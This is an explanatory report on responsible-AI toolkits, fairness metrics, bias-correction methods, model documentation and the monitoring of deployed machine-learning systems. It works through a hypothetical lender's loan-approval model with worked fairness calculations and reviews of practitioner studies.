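# Responsible-AI toolkits and the monitoring of deployed AI systems

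## What the toolkits are and what monitoring involves

A responsible-AI toolkit is software, a template or a list of questions that helps people find, record or reduce harm from an AI system. The term covers programming libraries that compare a model's results for different groups of people, short documents that describe what a model is for, checklists that a team completes before launch, and services that collect measurements from a system while the public uses it. An organisation can have several of these without having anyone monitor the system in use.

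A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide which loan applications to approve. Before launch, its data scientists ran a fairness test, which the model passed, and answered every question on a responsible-AI checklist. Later the lender starts advertising to a different kind of borrower, or a data supplier switches from reporting annual income to monthly income. Either change may shift approvals, perhaps to the disadvantage of one group, and the earlier test result and checklist would not show the shift. Who at the lender would notice, and what could that person do about it?

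Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and describe "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns technically valid answers while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. Processor and memory use, which computing departments usually track, can look normal throughout, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. More testing before launch helps only up to a point, because a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

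### Basic terms

Deployment is the period in which a system is in at least partial working use, so a pilot at one branch of the lender counts. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Ground truth is the real outcome used to check a prediction. For the lender, it is whether the borrower repaid, which the lender may not know for years. Reference data are the data, usually from training or launch, that the lender compares with live applications. If this month's applicants report much lower incomes than those in the reference data, something has changed, but the lender needs repayment records to tell whether the model's decisions have become worse.

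A threshold is a value, set in advance, at which a measurement counts as a problem. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the lender may not legally use against them.

### Tests, records and monitoring

To test for fairness, the lender's data scientists ran the model on a fixed set of applications and compared the results between groups. Their finding holds for one version of the model and one set of data, at one moment. Libraries for such tests usually supply ready-made fairness metrics and algorithms that reduce the bias those metrics reveal, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

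The checklist is a record, as is a model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Records are useful because somebody has to think about each question to fill them in, and a colleague or a regulator can read the answers later. But filling one in involves no new measurement, and a record can go out of date without any visible sign.

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system, whether every second or every quarter. Rao and colleagues define it more broadly as any type of measurement after deployment, including tracking, evaluation and data collection, so a single field study would qualify. The lender's problem requires repetition, because detecting a change takes at least two measurements. Naveed and colleagues do not rank continuous monitoring above scheduled monitoring, because the right choice depends on how fast the evidence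 arrives, how severe a failure would be and what the measurement costs.

The difference between testing and monitoring is in how people use the software. If the lender reran its launch-day fairness test each month on recent applications, it would be using the same code for monitoring. Few organisations seem to do this. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), only a small portion of participants reported monitoring fairness or accessibility. NIST's *New Report*, a March 2026 web summary of AI 800-4, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the field's open questions.

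### Operational oversight

Monitoring can run for years without affecting anything. The lender might compute approval rates every night and store them in a file that no one opens. Operational oversight is monitoring tied to a threshold and a named person with the power to change or stop the system. At the lender, the head of credit risk could get an alert when the approval rate for any protected group falls below a set value, and have the authority to send all applications to human underwriters until someone finds the cause. Staff need the threshold to tell a bad night from an ordinary one, and the head of credit risk needs the authority to do more than forward the alert.

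Engineers already have a format for such arrangements, the runbook, which *AI Application Operations* (2026) borrows from the practice of keeping large websites running. A runbook is a guide, written before any trouble starts, that names the owner of a problem, the steps for assessing it and the fallback, such as a return to the previous model. Staff log each response and link it to the signal that prompted it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template that developers, auditors or regulators can use to set out an oversight arrangement and judge whether it is coherent, effective and feasible. A completed template does not show that the oversight it describes takes place.

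Little research covers how to join these parts together. Nirujan and colleagues examined 44 studies that turn responsible-AI principles into engineering mechanisms. Many of the studies detect, document or govern one part of a system's life, but few connect live signals and human accountability with evidence of compliance in a loop that leads back to the system. Relatively few give concrete ways of assigning responsibility to people. The exact counts call for some caution because the reviewers' initial agreement on which full texts to include was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled the conflicts by discussion. They also surveyed only publications, so the review would miss a bank that has excellent procedures but chooses not to publish them.

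### The six stages of monitoring

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The division is useful because product descriptions tend to call these activities "monitoring" without distinguishing between them.

*Define* starts from the system's purpose and the harm its failure would do, and produces a specification of the metrics to track, the rules that incoming data must satisfy, the reference data and the thresholds. The lender's earlier test data can become reference data, and its earlier checklist may already list the groups that matter. *Observe* collects and stores evidence from live traffic, such as the applications received, the decisions returned and the time each decision took.

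In the *detect* stage, software compares that evidence with the specification and produces candidate findings, for example that this week's income figures look different from those in the reference data. These are only candidates because a changed distribution may be harmless, and the comparison does not identify its cause. The *notify* stage presents findings to people as an alert, a report or a chart on a dashboard. People receive alerts automatically but have to check a dashboard themselves.

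*Analyse* begins with the alert, adds logs, context and human judgement, and should end with an account of the problem's cause and severity. An analyst at the lender might discover that the supplier had switched to monthly incomes, so every applicant appeared to earn a twelfth of the true amount. *Respond* starts from that diagnosis and ends with a changed system. The lender could correct the data feed, restore an earlier model, retrain the current one or suspend automated decisions. The reviewers coded a technique as a response only if it changed the system or set a change in motion, which excluded sending an alert.

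A guardrail is a filter that blocks or alters an input or output in real time, going straight from detection to action without analysis. This works when engineers can specify beforehand what is unacceptable. A guardrail on the lender's model could reject an application with a negative income, but it would not catch a gradual fall in approvals for one group, because each decision looks reasonable on its own.

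In the sources the review covers, software does most of the detection and sends the automated alerts. People still choose most of the metrics and do much of the work of tracing causes. A product the lender buys may therefore take over detection and alerting, while the lender's own staff remain responsible for choosing metrics and tracing causes.

### What there is to monitor

NIST's report sorts monitoring into six categories by purpose. NIST derived them from participants' remarks at three workshops and from excerpts of the 87 papers it reviewed. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten US federal agencies attended the workshops, which were held in April and May 2025. NIST had mainly frontier generative systems in mind, but it considers the concepts relevant to other machine learning. Each category has a counterpart at the lender.

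| Category in NIST AI 800-4 | What it measures | Possible measurement at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of approved borrowers who repay |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Delay before a decision; failed requests |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | How often loan officers overrule the model |
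| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Signs that applicants have learned which false entries win approval |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Approval rates by protected group |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that spread widely beyond the system | Whether whole districts lose access to credit |

Fairness has no category of its own. The table lists the lender's approval rates under compliance, but a product manager might put them under functionality and a city council under large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Each department may therefore assume that another is responsible for the measurement. A larger share of the workshop participants' remarks concerned human factors, while the papers gave more of their attention to security. Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both.

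Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring by where it takes place in the system, rather than by purpose as NIST does. They describe five layers. The preprocessing layer receives and prepares data. The inference layer takes the prepared input and produces the model's output. The agentic layer exists only in systems that use a language model to plan, use tools and carry out several steps. The serving infrastructure layer consists of the computers, storage and networks the system runs on. The application and business layer is where people or other software act on the output. A fault can start in one layer and become visible in another. The income error, for example, would enter during preprocessing, but the lender would first see it as an odd pattern of refusals. Monitoring only the model would miss the error, because the model would be working as designed.

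None of the 94 sources monitors all five layers, and only eight monitor four. Many systems, including the lender's, have no agentic layer, so four layers would be complete coverage for them. The stronger evidence that monitoring is narrow is that so few sources reach four layers and that most attention goes to inference. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review, reports a similar imbalance in responsible-AI tools generally, which concentrate on evaluating model outputs and leave other crucial stages of development unsupported.

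Naveed and colleagues mapped 60 monitoring tools: 22 open-source tools, 24 hosted commercial services, four services from cloud providers, four systems that companies built for themselves and six research prototypes. A tool's price and type are poor predictors of what it covers. TensorFlow Data Validation and Evidently are both open source, but the first covers only preprocessing, while the second covers preprocessing, inference and the agentic layer. The five broadest tools (Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise) are all hosted commercial services and cover four layers each.

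The map has limits as a buyer's guide. Tool websites make up 39 of the 94 sources, so for many products the stated coverage is the vendor's own description, and few of the tools have been formally evaluated in live use. The reviewers also had to leave out products whose terms restrict research use or comparison with competitors, so some commercial tools are missing for reasons unrelated to their quality.

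### From fairness libraries to agent monitors

By about 2008 software developers had settled on continuous quality checks under the name DevOps, and specialists later adapted the practice to machine learning as MLOps. Responsible-AI toolkits developed separately. In October 2018 Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, introduced IBM's open-source library of fairness metrics and bias-reducing algorithms, and gave mortgage lending as one setting that needed it. Microsoft Research developed a comparable library, Fairlearn. Governance in those years rested mainly on high-level principles and documentation checklists; engineering mechanisms such as live checks and audit logs became a large part of the research only after 2023. The literature on monitoring also grew, from two of the 94 sources in 2017 to 22 in 2025, and industry material outnumbered academic work each year from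 2023. Language models changed monitoring because their outputs can vary even when the inputs are similar. Teams now have to judge the quality of each answer as well as check that the service is running, as Weston (2026) reports in *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*. By July 2026 the products that Whiting (2026) describes in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* could follow an agent through a multi-step task and show which tools it called and where an error arose. Larger firms were buying the specialist companies. ClickHouse, a database company, bought Langfuse in January, and Cisco bought Galileo in April. By early October, according to Daws (2026) in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, Dynatrace had completed its purchase of Arize, which put two of the map's five broadest tools under one owner.

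## Testing a model for unfairness before launch

The lender's fairness test used three facts about each past applicant: which group the person belonged to, whether the model would approve the loan, and whether the person would repay it. The data scientists ran 10,000 applications through the model and counted the results for two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
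| Would repay | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Approved | 4,800 | 1,020 |
| Approved and would repay | 4,000 | 840 |
| Approved and would not repay | 800 | 180 |

The example assumes that the test data are complete, but a real lender learns who repays only by lending, so it knows little about the people it refused.

### Four fairness metrics

In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. For example, P(D = 1 | G = B) is the share of group B's applicants whom the model approves.

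The selection-rate ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the most favoured group:

selection-rate ratio = P(D = 1 | G = B) ÷ P(D = 1 | G = A)

The model approves 51% of group B and 60% of group A, so the ratio is 0.85. By custom, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in 1978 US guidelines on hiring and other employment decisions, and people now use it in lending and many other areas. The lender used this rule, so its model passed. The ratio is easy to compute because it requires no repayment data, but it doesn't distinguish refused applicants who would have repaid from those who would have defaulted.

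Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay, and requires the model to approve the same share of them in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The model does worse here. It approves 4,000 of group A's 5,000 repayers (80%) and 840 of group B's 1,200 (70%). At group A's rate, 120 more creditworthy people in group B would have got a loan. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large in samples of this size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 percentage points. With only 100 repayers in group B, the interval would run from about 1 to 19, and the lender would be much less certain of the gap's size.

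Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for people who would not repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The model approves 800 of group A's 3,000 non-repayers (26.7%) and 180 of group B's 800 (22.5%). Its approval rate is therefore lower for group B among both repayers and non-repayers. AI Fairness 360, IBM's library, summarises equalised odds as the average of these two gaps in approval rate, which is about 7 points here. This average can mislead, because a gap that favours one group among repayers can cancel a gap that favours the other among non-repayers.

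Predictive parity starts from the approved applicants and asks how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The answer is 83.3% for group A and 82.4% for group B. A manager who watched only the default rates on approved loans would see almost no difference between the groups.

The cut-off matters as much as the metric. If the lender applied the 0.8 rule to its approval rates among repayers, the model would pass again, because 70% divided by 80% is 0.875. It would fail a rule that allowed a gap of at most five percentage points. A library can compute all these numbers, but someone at the lender has to decide which metric to use and how large a gap to allow.

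### Why the metrics conflict

It would be convenient to require all four, but this is generally impossible when the groups' true repayment rates differ. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of its repayers whom the model approves, f the share of its non-repayers whom the model approves, and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. Approved repayers make up pt of the group and approved non-repayers make up (1 − p)f, so

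v = pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

which rearranges to

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

Suppose a lending model approves the same share of repayers in two groups (equal opportunity), and the same share of approved applicants repay in each group (predictive parity). If the groups' overall repayment rates differ, the model must approve different shares of their non-repayers, so it fails equalised odds. The exceptions are a model that never approves a non-repayer and one that never approves a repayer.

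In the lender's test, 62.5% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose the data scientists raised group B to group A's levels of 80% for t, the share of repayers approved, and 83.3% for v, the share of approved borrowers who repay. The model would then approve 960 repayers and 192 non-repayers in group B. Those 192 are 24% of group B's non-repayers, compared with 26.7% for group A. To match group A's rate, the model would have to approve about 21 more non-repayers, which would lower group B's v to 81.8%. The conflict between equal v and equalised odds is mild here because the groups' repayment rates are close. If only 40% of group B would repay, equalised odds at group A's levels would lower group B's v to 66.7%. One in three approved borrowers from group B would then default, compared with one in six from group A.

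Requiring equal selection rates can also conflict with requiring equal error rates. If p is the share of a group who would repay, t is the share of repayers the model approves, and f is the share of non-repayers it approves, the group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. Two groups with equal t and f but different p therefore have different selection rates unless t = f, which would make approvals unrelated to repayment. Even a perfect model would approve 62.5% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.96, which satisfies the 0.8 rule but not exact parity.

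Bellamy and colleagues credit the general result to Kleinberg and others (2017) and give a practical example. ProPublica, a news organisation, and Northpointe, which sold a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, publicly disputed whether the tool was biased. ProPublica pointed to unequal error rates for Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both could be right about the numbers because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

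The choice therefore depends on which mistake does the most harm and on how far the lender trusts its outcome data. Equal opportunity suits a lender whose main worry is refusing people who would repay. But three of the four metrics rely on repayment records being a fair measure of borrowers. If group B's past borrowers defaulted more often because the lender charged them higher interest, using these metrics would mean treating the results of that policy as a fact about the borrowers. Only the selection-rate ratio does not use repayment records. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that no single metric is best in all contexts, which is why they put so many into one library.

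### What the libraries take in and give back

The arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but fairness libraries save time when there are many groups, metrics and model versions to compare. Many libraries exist, and *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined maintenance and outside contributions across 61 open-source fairness tools. Four well-known toolkits show the range of tools available.

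| Toolkit | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | A table of applicants with outcomes, protected characteristics and optional weights; the favourable outcome and the historically advantaged group | Metrics with explanations; a corrected dataset or corrected predictions |
| Fairlearn | True outcomes, predictions and a protected characteristic for each person | Any chosen metric for each group, with the largest gap; corrected models |
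| Aequitas | A table of decisions, outcomes and characteristics, loaded in Python or through a website | An audit report comparing groups |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | A dataset in Amazon's cloud, a file naming the outcome and group columns, and a model to query | Bias metrics before and after training; estimates of how much each input influenced predictions |

Before the AI Fairness 360 library computes anything, the user has to declare which group has historically had an advantage. With one dataset, the library can compare the rate of favourable outcomes between groups. With a second dataset containing the model's predictions, it can also compare errors. Each correction produces a new dataset with a pointer to the previous one, so an auditor can retrace what the data scientists changed. The first release had more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms. The README (the project's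 introductory file), as reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, lists 15 algorithms.

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and now has volunteer maintainers, defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people, such as withholding a loan or working less well for some users. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, includes a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads the user to a suitable metric. In 2018 its licence did not allow commercial use. Clarify is a service inside Amazon's machine-learning platform, so a team that already trains its models there can run the analysis as one more job.

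Fairlearn is the library most clearly under active maintenance in 2026. piwheels' *fairlearn*, a list of the package's releases, includes version 0.13.0 from 19 October 2025 and version 0.14.0 from 7 June 2026, although the developers still label the software "alpha", an early stage of development. AI Fairness 360 looks close to dormant. The most recent version in piwheels' *aif360* is 0.6.1, from April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, with figures from 2025, counts two code changes in a year and 210 open issues. People still use it, as the same page records about 21,600 downloads a month. Its age doesn't make its selection-rate ratios any less correct, but it supports Python only up to version 3.11 and needs particular versions of many other packages, which may clash with the rest of a team's software. The maintenance status of Aequitas and Clarify in 2026 is less clear. Clarify is a hosted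 service that Amazon can alter or withdraw without publishing a new package, so customers have to follow Amazon's service notices.

None of the four definitions transfers easily to a model that writes text, because a chatbot's reply is not a favourable or unfavourable decision. The metrics in AI Fairness 360's README are for labelled datasets and models that predict labels. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* lists support for a newer Python version, fixes and better documentation, but nothing for generative models. Amazon extended Clarify to language models in 2023 and 2024, with tests that include toxic output and a preference for stereotyped sentences. In March 2025, according to Oracle's *Release Notes*, the company added a similar test to its Guardian AI library, which measures whether a language model's output is more toxic when it concerns one group than another. Such tests cover one kind of harm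 in isolated outputs. Practitioners who build conversational systems want to assess whole dialogues, including manipulation and inappropriate tone, and according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the standard fairness libraries largely lack the means to do so.

### Three ways to correct a gap

If the lender decides that the gap between 80% and 70% is unacceptable, it can change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's decisions afterwards.

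Reweighing changes the data. It gives each past applicant a weight so that, in the weighted data, repayment is unrelated to group membership. For a person in group g with outcome y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. If the lender's training data resembled its test data, the weights would be as follows.

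| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 × 0.62 ÷ 0.50 = 0.992 | 0.80 × 0.38 ÷ 0.30 = 1.013 |
| Group B | 0.20 × 0.62 ÷ 0.12 = 1.033 | 0.20 × 0.38 ÷ 0.08 = 0.950 |

After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 62%. The data scientists then retrain the model, with mistakes on group B's repayers counting slightly more than before. The method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights, and the finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input. But the method doesn't guarantee anything about the model's decisions. The two groups' repayment rates were already similar, so the lender's weights are all close to 1, and reweighing would probably do little about the ten-point gap. The gap more likely has another cause, such as credit records that contain less information about group B's applicants. When repayment rates differ widely, the weights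 have more effect, but they also make the training data misstate how often each group repays.

Training under a fairness constraint puts the lender's chosen metric into the training problem. For equal opportunity the task becomes

minimise the error rate, subject to |t(A) − t(B)| ≤ ε

where t(A) and t(B) are the approval rates among each group's repayers and ε is the largest gap the lender will accept, say 0.02. Both AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn include exponentiated gradient reduction, a method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. It turns the constraint into a penalty. In each round an ordinary learning algorithm trains a model that keeps errors and penalties low. If the model approves too few of group B's repayers, the penalty for that gap goes up and the next round starts. After many rounds the method returns a set of models and a probability for each, and picks one at random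 whenever it makes a decision.

The lender can directly control the metric it cares about, but it has to train many models and will usually give up some accuracy. The random choice is awkward in lending because two identical applicants could receive different answers, and a loan officer would struggle to explain why. The limit ε is enforced only on the training data, so the gap among new applicants may be larger.

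Adjusting decision thresholds does not change the model. Suppose the model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and the lender approves everyone above 60. The lender could lower the cut-off for group B until 960 of the 1,200 repayers (80%) pass. It would then approve 120 more people who repay and, if applicants just below the old cut-off repay no more often than those above it, at least 26 more who default. Bellamy and colleagues note that this kind of correction is easy to apply to an existing model because it needs no retraining. Fairlearn's tool for this is ThresholdOptimizer. Fairlearn version 0.13.0 extended this tool and the library's exponentiated gradient method to data with more than two dimensions, such as images. With threshold adjustment, equalised odds is harder to reach than equal opportunity because the software has to match two rates at once and may need to choose at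 random between cut-offs for some applicants.

The larger problem with separate thresholds for different groups is legal. The lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and has to treat two people with the same score differently because of it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, describe this as direct discrimination. A lender may therefore be legally barred from using a correction that a library offers in a few lines of code.

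Any of the three can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. The lender could achieve equal opportunity by refusing 500 more of group A's repayers, which would bring both groups to 70% and help nobody in group B. Computer scientists call this levelling down. Oracle changed Guardian AI's correction method in April 2024 to avoid it. A lender using another library should compare each group's rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between them.

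### How practitioners use the libraries

Early research examined whether the libraries suited their intended users. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021), Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits, held a focus group and an interview, and anonymously surveyed practitioners. They found gaps between what the toolkits did and what people in companies needed.

Deng and colleagues (2022) had industry practitioners think aloud while they learned and used fairness toolkits, then used an anonymous online survey to check how widely the findings applied. Some participants who regarded sex as a sensitive characteristic tried to reduce bias by deleting it from the data. This usually fails, because other inputs, such as occupation, can carry much of the same information. Deleting it also removes the column the lender would need to compute any of the four metrics.

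Balayn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the toolkit from the effect of the person using it. In 2022 they interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners, of whom 11 already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AI Fairness 360 and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. Everyone worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a second task, predicting how heavily patients would use medical services.

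Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally talk about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair outputs, trade-offs between metrics and possible corrections. This is a benefit, but the software may not have caused all of it, because the second task always followed a long conversation about harm. One participant said that the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

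The toolkits also encouraged a mechanical approach. Six of the ten participants with no fairness experience took them at face value, as did four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot. These participants ran every available metric without considering what it meant, or declared the model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Participants' approach apparently depended on how they had learned about fairness, and did not differ notably between toolkits. All ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to fit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at all the metrics without reflecting on them. These numbers are small. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about the subject, so practice in the average company could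 well be worse.

The toolkits had no visible effect, good or bad, on whether participants thought about harms beyond unequal outputs, for example by asking whether a hospital should be making this prediction at all.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, reports that toolkit adoption has grown. Studies from before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and similar toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe practitioners who use these toolkits in their daily work, often to audit products, and who adapt them to their own systems. Some companies have built their own testing procedures, and some developers now test habitually, especially where their employer supports it. Practitioners praise the toolkits for saving them from writing everything themselves.

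Practitioners' understanding has not kept up with the toolkits. The review cites interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between disparate impact (the selection-rate ratio) and equal opportunity. The lender's model passes on the first measure, but the second reveals 120 creditworthy people without a loan. Several studies report that short deadlines lead to superficial tests, and practitioners worry that the work is turning into box-ticking. In regulated fields such as finance, companies often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people with the expertise to do it. Generative models have made the problem worse, because practitioners struggle to say what a fair output would be or which groups it might affect.

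The review's account of misuse draws partly on its writers' own earlier findings, since Deng and Balayn, who led the studies of 2022 and 2023, are among them. The review also compares different people in different years, so the rise in adoption is plausible but hard to quantify.

Public code provides evidence that does not depend on interviews. In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that import a fairness toolkit. They found 1,096 candidates, nearly half of which were course materials or code for reproducing research papers. After removing these, other unsuitable projects and duplicates, they had 20 projects that applied machine learning to a practical problem. Developers of these projects mostly used the toolkits to measure unfairness, adding the metrics early and seldom changing them afterwards.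 They rarely used the toolkits to correct unfairness, and when they did, the corrections came later and did not last long.

This is weaker evidence about companies than it may seem. Banks do not publish their credit models on GitHub, and 19 of the 20 projects had two or fewer stars, which users give to mark their interest. Unchanged code also does not prove that a test ran only once, since a team can run the same code every time it retrains a model.

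### What the launch result leaves open

The confidence intervals around the lender's launch figures account for chance in drawing the sample, but not for a change in who applies, which the lender's new advertising might cause. The margin is narrow because 60 fewer approvals among group B's 2,000 applicants would lower the ratio from 0.85 to 0.8.

Staff can also change the result without changing the model. A credit manager who raises the cut-off score after a bad quarter alters all four metrics, and loan officers who overrule refusals more often for one group alter the rates that applicants experience. Corrections can also become outdated as the distribution of scores shifts. A lower threshold that let through 80% of group B's repayers at launch may later let through 74% or 86%, and the lender can find out only by recalculating the rate on live data.

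When Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners to name limitations of fairness metrics and correction methods, only 20% mentioned that the data might change.

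## Documentation, checklists and governance platforms

The lender's data scientists know which applications they used for the fairness test, which model version they tested and what they found. If they leave, the lender has only what they wrote down. Such records usually go in model cards, datasheets and system cards.

A model card describes one model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) recounts that they wanted cards to give test results for separate groups, such as people of different ages, sexes or races, and for combinations of these groups. The lender's card would name the model's version and purpose, describe the 10,000 test applications, and report the approval rate among each group's repayers. Its limitations section should warn that these results apply only to applicants like those in the test data.

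A datasheet describes a dataset by answering questions about why it was collected, what each record contains, how it was cleaned and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and wrote the questions. A lender's datasheet might state that incomes are annual, which would help an analyst work out why applicants' incomes suddenly appeared too low. Data cards are a later format with similar contents, including where the data came from and how well the data represent people, according to *MetaGAI* (2026).

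A system card covers a whole product, including any filters and safeguards around the model. AI companies publish them for large language models, but the contents vary widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail, including the risks of letting it act as an agent. A system card for the lender would include the cut-off score and the loan officers' power to overrule the model, since both affect who gets a loan.

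Developers normally write these documents about their own work and choose what to include. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a qualitative study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. A lender that buys its model depends on the vendor to write the card and keep it current, and the contract may not cover the cost of that work.

### How complete published cards are

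Most measurements of completeness come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card in October 2022, though these models received 90.5% of all downloads. They searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that mark each section and found training details in 74.3%, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Cards that reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which in the lender's case would hide the ten-point gap between groups.

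Later studies used other methods. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes inspecting a sample of 500 models by hand, and Mamirov and colleagues rated the depth of 100 cards. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool produces an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of facts about a model such as its data, licence and known limits.

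| Study | What it covered | Method | Share with information on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards from 2022 | Keyword search | 15.4% |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500-model sample | Inspection by hand | About 26% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Rating as detailed, mentioned or absent | Over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Extraction tool | 0% (the field for metrics) |

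The results range from 0% to over 90% largely because the studies differed in what they counted and how. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, with evaluation under 52 of them and usage information under 97, so a keyword search will miss some sections. The extraction tool found no metrics and no statement of intended use in nearly 98,000 models. This is implausible, since Liang and colleagues had found many cards that describe what a model is for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. Mamirov and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 100 cards, which may be better than average. The hand inspection is probably the best guide to what a human reader would find, although its sample is small.

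In three of the four studies, developers described how a model was built more often than its risks. In the 2026 data, the documentation named the datasets for 39% of models, gave technical limitations for 17% and included a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset were much better documented, and 49% of them had stated limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. The overall figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022. The two studies differ too much in method and coverage to prove that nothing changed, but they show no sign of improvement.

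A field can also be filled in without containing useful information. Erfan and colleagues found a description in 99.99% of their records, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. The tool may have inserted some of the placeholders itself, but a buyer who checked only that the field was filled in would still learn nothing about the model.

Less popular models have poorer documentation. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of Hugging Face models have no model card. Many models are adapted from others, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's and more often contains wording typical of automatic generation. An adapted model may behave differently from its parent, so its users need new information.

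These figures describe public models, which developers mostly document voluntarily. A bank's internal records may be much fuller, particularly where the law requires them. Lack of time is a weak reason for writing a sparse model card. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed cards in an average of 40 minutes each, although the tests that a good card reports take far longer.

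Language models can now draft cards and check them for gaps. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether public documents covered each item in a list, and scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. A low score can prompt a developer to fill a gap, but documents that score well may still be inaccurate. When drafting a card, a language model can collect facts scattered across several files, but, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* points out, summarising cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

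### When somebody should update a record

A model card usually has a version number and a date, but someone has to notice when it needs updating. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* cites 2022 research showing that developers often fail to revise documentation when they update a model, and adds that their revisions may be too vague to help users anticipate the changes. Mamirov and colleagues also say that major updates rarely lead to new documentation, but they did not measure how often. The problem is plausible and widely reported, but its extent is hard to estimate.

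The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes the *RAI Toolkit*, an online set of questions for AI projects. In the deployment stage, teams have to update model and data cards "as needed", which leaves the timing to them. CDAO also asks whether the team and its vendor have budgeted for updating cards and for continuous monitoring, which is useful to settle before signing a contract.

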